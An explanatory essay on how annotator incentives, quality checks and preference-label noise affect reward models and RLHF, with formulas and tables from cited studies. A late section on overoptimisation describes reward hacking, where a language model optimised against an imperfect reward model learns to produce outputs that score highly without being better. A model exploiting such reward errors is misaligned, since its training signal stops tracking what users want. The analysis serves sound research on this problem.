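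This makes sense if the experts know the right answer, or if the developer wants everybody to apply the same policy. But it can remove careful readers who have different preferences, and it gives those who stay a reason to guess what the reviewer would choose instead of reporting their own view. Daniel and colleagues cite research that found scoring workers on whether their answers match is particularly useful for collecting common knowledge, because workers know they need to match. A project to learn what different users prefer has the opposite aim.

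Checks against the majority can also be too weak. In one scheme that Daniel and colleagues describe, researchers treated workers as cheaters if they disagreed with the consensus more than 67% of the time. A worker who picks at random between two outputs would disagree about half the time and usually go undetected.

### How many labels it takes to judge an annotator

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this problem mathematically in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. An annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ guesses on a fifth of the pairs. The company wants to estimate $\eta$, but it can't tell from a single label whether the annotator guessed.

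One option is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The chance that the two labels match is

$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they match no more often than chance. If careful annotators match the expert 73% of the time, $c$ is 0.46.

Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead, and comparing each person's two answers:

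$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ allows for careful annotators who change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0, a careful annotator always gives the same answer. If it is 1, a careful annotator's second answer matches the first only half the time.

The table applies these formulas to distinguishing an annotator who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of the items. The last column gives the number of checks that keeps the chance of mistaking either for the other at about 5% or less. The first row covers a yes-or-no question with a known answer, such as whether a picture shows a husky, and assumes that careful annotators always get it right.

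| Check | Always careful | Guesses on a fifth | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 100% right | 90% right | 29 |
| Repeated pair, $\delta = 0.02$ | 99% match | 89% match | About 60 |
| Expert's choice, $c = 0.46$ | 73% match | 68% match | About 1,060 |
| Repeated pair, $\delta = 0.64$ | 68% match | 64% match | About 1,870 |

A few extra mismatches from careless work are hard to notice when careful annotators also disagree with the check a quarter of the time. They would be easy to see if careful work were nearly perfect.

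Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under a more optimistic assumption, that the expert knows the true probability that people prefer each answer. They took these probabilities from four preference datasets or from models that predict preferences. On three of the datasets, an expert needed to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator for a reasonably reliable verdict. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would require experts to redo a large share of the work. The company might as well hire experts to label everything, but it would still need a way to check their work.

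The expert check can favour a careless annotator over a careful one on pairs where the expert tends to disagree with careful annotators. Suppose careful annotators choose answer A 80% of the time on some pair, while the expert chooses B 80% of the time. A careful annotator then matches the expert only 32% of the time, while one who tosses a coin matches 50% of the time.

Repeated pairs avoid this problem because they compare people only with themselves. How well they work depends on $\delta$, which Liu and colleagues expect to be small and set to 0.02 in one set of simulations. In the experiment reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again after three days 68% of the time. If they were all paying full attention, $\delta$ was 0.64, and an expert whose choices match careful annotators 73% of the time would be a more efficient check. The experiment was small,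 so 0.64 is a rough estimate at best. A company would need to measure $\delta$ on its own task before relying on repeats.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. People in a hurry may follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. They would pass the repetition test. An expert might not catch them either, because experts may also prefer longer answers.

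Liu and colleagues also examine two ways to base pay on the checks. A company can pay a fixed bonus to annotators who give enough consistent answers, or it can raise pay steadily with the share of consistent answers. In both cases, it does worse than if it could directly observe how carefully annotators work. With $n$ checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the fixed bonus and $1/n$ for the steady scheme. Four times as many checks therefore cut the shortfall by slightly more than half under the bonus and by three quarters under the steady scheme.

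These results assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay. If they care only about average earnings, the steady scheme works as well as direct observation, however many checks are made. But either scheme pays for consistency, so it would also reward an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

### Contractors, crowd workers and specialists

OpenAI moved away from anonymous piecework early. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), it screened candidates for InstructGPT by testing whether they agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and rankings of outputs. About 75% of the annotators were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Just over half were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work, so outsiders can't tell whether the company kept these practices.

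For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI paid contractors by the hour. Candidates first did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every annotator. A comparison took ten minutes on average, partly because the material was difficult to assess. There were only 56 contractors, and the five most active supplied about half of the data.

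Anthropic's first large preference dataset was closer to ImageNet's arrangement. About 80% of it came from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had the platform's "Master" qualification. The researchers selected workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and did not select for agreement. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

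The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, although clicking on the link would have revealed the problem. Workers paid by the task have little reason to click. But the researchers didn't compare the two kinds of pay on this point, so the mistake can't be attributed to piecework alone.

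Since then, developers have used specialists more, such as the people with graduate degrees who labelled part of MultiPref. Some projects ask specialists to write scoring criteria instead of choosing between answers. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria, and a language model checks whether a response meets them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) uses similar criteria as the reward when training a model.

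Written criteria bring part of the task closer to ImageNet's. "Does the response tell the user to call an ambulance?" is a yes-or-no question that several people can answer and a reviewer can check, so known-answer items become useful again. The harder judgment moves to the specialists who decide which criteria to include and how many points each is worth. If they forget something important, no score will reflect it, just as a mistake in a category's definition can affect all of its pictures.

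Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026. In the notice Kauffman reproduces, Amazon attributes the decision to an "assessment" and gives no further reason. The news broke on August 25, so workers had about a month to prepare. Most of those Kauffman encountered heard about it from one another. Now that the original marketplace has closed, researchers can no longer repeat ImageNet's labelling there, as Han and colleagues did. If they ran a new study on another platform, they would change the workforce along with whatever else they were testing.

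### Annotators who use chatbots, and chatbots as annotators

Paying by the task also rewards annotators who hand the work to a machine. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% did so when they got no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to copy and paste cut use by about half.

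These figures come from writing tasks early in the history of chatbots, so they can't be used as the rate for preference labels today. The incentive is similar, though, since pasting two long answers into a chatbot is much faster than reading them. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect in preference labelling, because the annotator submits a click rather than text whose style might reveal it.

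Annotators who consult a chatbot might even do better on the usual checks. A chatbot will often make the same choice when a pair is repeated, and annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. Agreement could rise while the number of independent human judgments falls. If the chatbot tends to choose confident answers with false details, these annotators may all submit the same error.

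Developers also use language models as annotators openly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two responses according to written principles, and used human labels for helpfulness. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. Using a model avoids the problems of low pay and fatigue, and a developer can cheaply repeat a question or swap the order of the answers.

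A model can also predict the average person's judgment well, as one did in *HumanAgencyBench*. But this is weak evidence that the average was right, and thousands of labels from one model contain far less independent evidence than thousands from different people. Developers still need people to find out where the model's judgments differ from what users want.

### Whether identified, better-paid annotators do better

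Published agreement rates don't show a clear benefit from vetting. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they hired a second group through the same companies without giving them the screening test. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did, by nearly five percentage points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The screening test was partly meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so it may have selected for something other than uniform judgment.

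WebGPT's annotators, who were paid by the hour and went through a trial period, agreed with one another 73% of the time. That is about ten percentage points higher than the agreement between Anthropic's crowd workers and its researchers, but the two projects differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to pay or vetting.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. The experienced AI safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed about the research proposals hardly more often than chance before discussing them.

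There is better evidence that the right people and incentives reduce errors when a correct answer exists. Ho and colleagues assigned pay at random and found that higher pay improved proofreading. Ecologists found mistakes in ImageNet's animal labels that its crowd workers had missed. In *Anveshan* (2010), Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a few trained annotators did better than a larger group of untrained crowd workers at choosing a word's meaning from many options. Snow and colleagues had got good results from crowd workers on an easier version of this task, with about three meanings per word instead of nine or ten.

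It is reasonable to expect similar gains for the parts of a preference judgment that depend on facts, such as whether a legal answer cites a real case. None of the preference projects described here has measured these gains, because none varied pay or anonymity while keeping the pairs the same. An experiment could randomly assign annotators to hourly or per-task pay, give both groups the same pairs in which one answer contains a known factual error, and count how often each group chose that answer. Both groups could include specialists and crowd workers, since specialists paid by the task have the same reason to hurry.

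## What label noise does to a trained model

Better pay and checks can't remove every careless label, so developers also rely on training to average the mistakes away. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks can learn to classify images even when wrong labels far outnumber right ones. Preference labels benefit less from this averaging because mistakes about a photograph can be spread over hundreds of wrong labels, while a comparison has only one wrong answer.

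### Image classifiers trained among random labels

Rolnick and colleagues added a number of pictures with randomly drawn labels for each correctly labelled picture in three standard collections. They trained networks on the resulting data, then tested them on pictures with clean labels.

| Collection | Categories | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 100 | Over 90% |
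| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10 | Over 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | Over 70% (five guesses allowed) |

A network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Random labels pull it in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels all pull the same way. In line with this explanation, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise.

A model can still learn the right category if that category gets more labels than any other. With 100 random labels for each correct one, about 10.9% of the labels on pictures of a seven are "seven", and each wrong digit gets 9.9%. That small lead was enough for a model to learn the digits. The lead is much larger with 1,000 categories. If random labels replace 80% of ImageNet's, the true category keeps about 20% of the labels and each wrong one gets 0.08%.

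A comparison between two responses has only one wrong answer, so every labelling error falls on it. Replacing 80% of preference labels with coin tosses leaves 60% right and 40% wrong. If half of the labels are flipped at random, a model can't learn preferences from them.

The experiment was also easier on the networks than real annotation would be, in two ways. First, Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, whereas a real annotator's mistake replaces a label that could have been correct. They found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Second, their random labels could depend on a picture's true category but not on the picture itself. When they made one wrong category more common than the others, the networks still performed well until it was nearly as common as the correct one. They did not test photographs that mislead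 most people who see them.

### The price of random flips

Suppose a share $p$ of careful annotators would choose output A, and each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A recorded vote for A is either an unflipped A or a flipped B:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

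As long as $e$ is below one half, label noise shrinks the more popular output's lead but does not reverse it. With enough data, a reward model can still rank the outputs correctly.

It may need a lot of data, though. Among $n$ votes on a close pair, A's share typically misses its true value by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many votes. Flipping a fraction $e$ of the votes multiplies the lead by $1-2e$, so the number of votes needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$.

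| Flip rate | Recorded share for A if 90% prefer it | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1 |
| 16% | 77% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

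The digits experiment gives a rough check on the rule that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the share that are informative. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, about 23 times as many. The informative share fell from one in 11 to one in 51, so under the rule the total should have risen by the square of 51/11, or 21.5 times.

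If the flips are random and a reward model can learn from many similar pairs together, collecting extra votes on each pair is an inefficient way to deal with the noise. At a flip rate of 16%, training with one vote per pair takes 2.2 times as many labels as training on clean data. A majority of three votes is wrong only 7% of the time, which cuts the number of pairs needed to 1.3 times the clean number. But each pair now takes three labels, so the total rises to about 4 times as many labels as clean data would require.

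Flips also shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded preference falls to 66% and the gap to 0.66. In the last stage of RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is then larger relative to the reward, so training changes the model less.

### When the errors lean one way

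This calculation assumes the same flip rate for every pair, but annotators were wrong 60% of the time on the misleading pairs in the earlier example. For those pairs, $1-2e$ is −0.2 and the lead changes sign, so more labels make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe the difference in terms of variance and bias. They study training on $N$ cheap labels that come from a language model. At each step, the labels suggest a direction in which to adjust the model being trained, and the expected squared error of that direction is

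$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual labels scatter, and $B$ is the bias, the consistent difference between the directions that cheap and human labels give. More labels reduce only the error from scatter. If $B$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 1 for both kinds of label, 100 human labels give an error of 0.01, and cheap labels cannot get below that, however many are used.

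Frankel and colleagues propose mixing the two kinds of label and relying more on the human ones when the bias is large. Their method treats human labels as unbiased, so it can't remove an error that the human annotators share.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure how much label noise a reward model tolerates by deliberately flipping some of its training labels. Shen and colleagues tried this with four preference datasets and four base models. Performance held up fairly well until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%.

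These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70% and it keeps 79% of that, its accuracy falls to about 55%, and it loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Label noise also changes the scores in a way that accuracy doesn't measure, since accuracy depends only on which output scores higher. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original reward model was overconfident.

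Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noise in preference labels affects the finished language model. They needed a known right answer for every pair of responses, so they trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these into four pairs.

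They then produced wrong labels in three ways: flipping labels at random, making choices more random when two scores were close, and adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. After training the smaller model with DPO, they counted how often its responses scored higher than those of the starting model.

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The number of labels needed also rises faster at higher noise rates. Going from 10% to 20% flipped labels multiplies it by 1.8, and going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse.

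The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But with all three, the better response in any pair was still more likely to be chosen. The experiment didn't test errors that annotators share, such as a preference for confident falsehoods, so the conclusion doesn't extend to them.

The type of noise affected which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs whose true scores were far apart. At one setting, this removed more than half the data but consistently improved results when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, which are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. A stricter setting removed too much data and made results worse. Developers can't copy this filter exactly because it used the true scores. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from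 the starting model generally didn't help.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested reward models by using them to pick the highest-scoring of 20 responses that a language model wrote to each prompt. GPT-5 then compared the selected response with the language model's ordinary response. The table shows how often the selected response won when the reward model had standard training.

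| Labels flipped by the researchers | Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | Qwen 3 1.7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen 3 1.7B, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 79.4% | 63.4% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 78.3% | 76.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 69.7% | 69.1% | 43.9% | 63.3% |

The datasets already contain errors, so the first row doesn't represent clean data. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the total to 32%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 44%. Reward models may therefore tolerate somewhat more noise than the left-hand column suggests.

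The 43.9% win rate is odd because a reward model that scored responses at random should win about half of the comparisons, if a randomly chosen response is as good as an ordinary one. This model apparently gave higher scores to worse responses. A small test sample or a difference in how the ordinary responses were generated could explain that.

### Telling a flipped label from a close call

Researchers who deliberately flip labels know which ones are wrong, but in real data they have to infer it, and the noise probably varies from pair to pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a hard case, in which errors cluster on the pairs that a reward model is least sure about. The model then has trouble distinguishing annotation errors from genuine ambiguity. The pairs in that paper are recorded sequences of an agent's behaviour, but the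 same difficulty arises with two similar answers to a question.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on what anyone can learn from one label. Suppose a researcher knows the true scores of both outputs, and a label is as likely to have been flipped as not. Even the best method for deciding whether it was flipped will be wrong with probability

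$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the scores. This is 50% when the scores are equal, 27% when they differ by 1, and 5% when they differ by 3.

To find every flipped label in a large dataset, the score differences within pairs would have to grow with the natural logarithm of the number of labels. For 100,000 labels the logarithm is 11.5, and with a score difference that large, about 99,999 in 100,000 careful annotators would agree. Few real pairs are that obvious, so a second annotator's opinion would often be more useful than a better algorithm.

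### Published noise rates

Gao and colleagues state that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, and Wang and colleagues repeat the range as a fact about real datasets. The sources for that range mostly measure disagreement rather than error. Gao and colleagues cite a rate of 19% to 37% for crowd workers' disagreement with reference judgements on one set of questions. If the reference judgements were as unreliable as the workers' own, independent error rates of 11% to 25% would produce the same figures. The error rate could be lower still if people simply preferred different answers.

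Several of the other figures in that range measure how often labels from reward models and language models differed from reference labels, rather than how often human annotators made mistakes.

Pan and colleagues took another approach and flagged suspicious labels in five datasets with Cleanlab, software that implements the general error-finding method Northcutt and colleagues applied to ImageNet:

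| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures can't be rates of random flips. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were randomly flipped, no reward model could match more than 52.2% of them, because random flips can't be predicted. Yet Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that matches 73.7% of SHP's labels. On HH-RLHF the limit would be 61%, but Sharma and colleagues correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels from a short list of features. Either most of the flagged labels are correct, or the labels contain errors regular enough for a model to learn.

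Pan and colleagues' task setup may explain many of the flags. Their reward models evaluate one response at a time, and the researchers count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about two for each of the 161,000 comparisons in its training set. They therefore seem to have treated each response as either good or bad. But the better response in a pair may still be poor, and labelling it good will then look like an error even though the annotator chose correctly.

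Flags can be unreliable even when the right answers are clearer. On ImageNet, crowd workers confirmed the recorded label for 46% of the images that Northcutt and colleagues had flagged as possible errors. A flag is a reason to have another person check the label, and the share of labels flagged reflects how predictable a dataset is as much as how many mistakes it contains.

### Training methods that allow for flips

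If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it on average. Let $L$ be the usual penalty for a recorded label, and $L'$ the penalty that the opposite label would have produced. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan replace $L$ with

$$\frac{(1-e)L - eL'}{1-2e}$$

A label is right with probability $1-e$. When it is flipped, $L$ and $L'$ swap places. Averaging over the two cases gives

$$\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,L_{\text{true}} = L_{\text{true}}$$

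because the terms for the opposite label cancel and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. The average penalty is therefore the one that clean labels would have produced.

To test the method, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true scores. They removed pairs with similar scores, so every remaining pair had a clear right answer, and flipped 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, as high as with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

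This experiment fits the method's assumptions exactly, because the researchers chose the flip rate and applied it to every pair. For real data, they suggest trying several values of $e$ and keeping whichever works best on held-out examples, though held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same kinds of error. On HH-RLHF, where the true rate is unknown, an assumed rate of 10% still gave better results than ordinary DPO.

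The correction can also do harm. For every label, it adds a constant push of $e/(1-2e)$ towards widening the gap between the two scores in the recorded direction. At an assumed error rate of 30%, this push is 0.75, compared with at most 1 for the ordinary training signal, and it continues however far apart the scores are. If the label is flipped, the push is in the wrong direction. These pushes balance out over many similar pairs, but they may not do so in a large model that memorises individual examples.

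Wang and colleagues use a different penalty, with $\Delta$ for the score of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

The ordinary penalty keeps growing as the model contradicts a label more strongly. This one levels off, so a label that conflicts with everything else the model has learned loses its influence. In the selection test, the penalty that levels off raised average win rates from 75.5% to 79.4% for Llama and from 63.9% to 70.1% for Qwen.

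Apart from a constant, this is the adjustment for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, with $e = 0.05$.

Wang and colleagues show that developers need only an upper limit on the flip rate, even if the rate varies between pairs. But the proof assumes that every pair has one right answer. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 30%, the formula counts every vote for B as an error, and the reward model learns that everyone prefers A.

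Luo and colleagues estimate a weight for each label instead of using a single flip rate. Training uses the label as given at a weight of 1, ignores it at one half, and reverses it at 0. Most labels keep a weight of 1, and the weight falls only when the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, language models trained this way did better than models trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. This may be because the unflipped labels contained errors of their own, or because reducing the weight of surprising labels helps for some other reason.

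This method also relies on most labels being right. Luo and colleagues point out that their formula gives the same result if someone reverses every label and every weight. Training starts from an ordinary DPO model because that model already agrees with most of the labels. If annotators share an error, the starting model will have learned it, and the weights may then discount the correct labels.

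### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Because RLHF searches for outputs that score highly, even a rare mistake in a reward model can spread.

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a feature that earns it an undeserved top score. Such outputs appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so they hardly change the reward model's measured accuracy. But if a developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the flaw soon takes over:

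| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the chosen output has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

An image classifier with an equally rare flaw would keep getting one photograph in 1,000 wrong, because its outputs don't affect which photographs it is given.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Scores from the smaller models kept rising. Scores from the large model rose at first and then fell, although the large model defined what counted as good. When the researchers selected the best of many outputs, the large model's score closely followed

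$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected outputs are from the language model's usual ones, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the smaller model's errors offset that improvement. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

Random label noise can contribute to this even though it has no overall direction. With limited data, flipped labels leave the scores for some kinds of output slightly too high and others slightly too low. These errors largely cancel in a test of average accuracy, but optimisation moves towards the outputs whose scores are too high. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes the general point that optimisation can amplify preference models' errors where a simple average would not.

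*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a cause that is present even when every label is right. Ordinary comparisons teach a reward model for video generators to score good videos above bad ones, but do not limit how much the scores of good videos can differ. Some good videos can then get exceptionally high scores because of a superficial feature, and a generator trained on those scores learns to produce that feature. Lian and colleagues add pairs of good videos to the training data and treat each pair as a tie, which pulls their scores together.

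How soon optimisation starts to do harm depends on the reward model and on how far training optimises against it. Chandna and colleagues, for instance, found no sign of such harm in their repeat experiment. The label error rate isn't enough to predict when harm will start, because two reward models with the same accuracy may make their errors on very different inputs.

### Noisy test labels

The labels that developers use to test a reward model usually come from the same process as its training labels. If 16% of the test labels are random flips, a perfect reward model will score 84%. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are flipped, a model whose true accuracy is $a$ will have a measured accuracy of $(1-2e)a + e$. With 16% flipped, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 77.2% and 70.4%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to 6.8 points.

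The highest score a reward model can reach against annotators' labels also depends on why the annotators disagree. When two annotators agree 73% of the time, a perfect reward model would score 84% if they disagree because of random slips, but only 73% if they disagree because some comparisons are toss-ups. A reward model that scores 73% could therefore be 11 points below the maximum or already at it.

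Random errors in the test labels don't change how models rank against each other, given a large enough test set, but errors that a model shares with the annotators can reverse the ranking. Suppose the worse answer is better written in one pair out of five, and the annotators mislabel only those pairs. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly scores 80%, while one that has learned to prefer good writing in the same way as the annotators scores 100%.

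Northcutt and colleagues found a milder version of this on ImageNet. With the original test labels, the larger network ResNet-50 outperforms the smaller ResNet-18. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 does better if the proportion of originally mislabelled images in the test set rises by just 6%. Larger networks seem to be better at reproducing regular patterns of error in the labels, which raises their scores on the original test set. The researchers could discover this because other people could re-examine the photographs. To check a reward model for the same problem, developers need test pairs that more careful annotators have judged separately, ideally with sources to check the facts.
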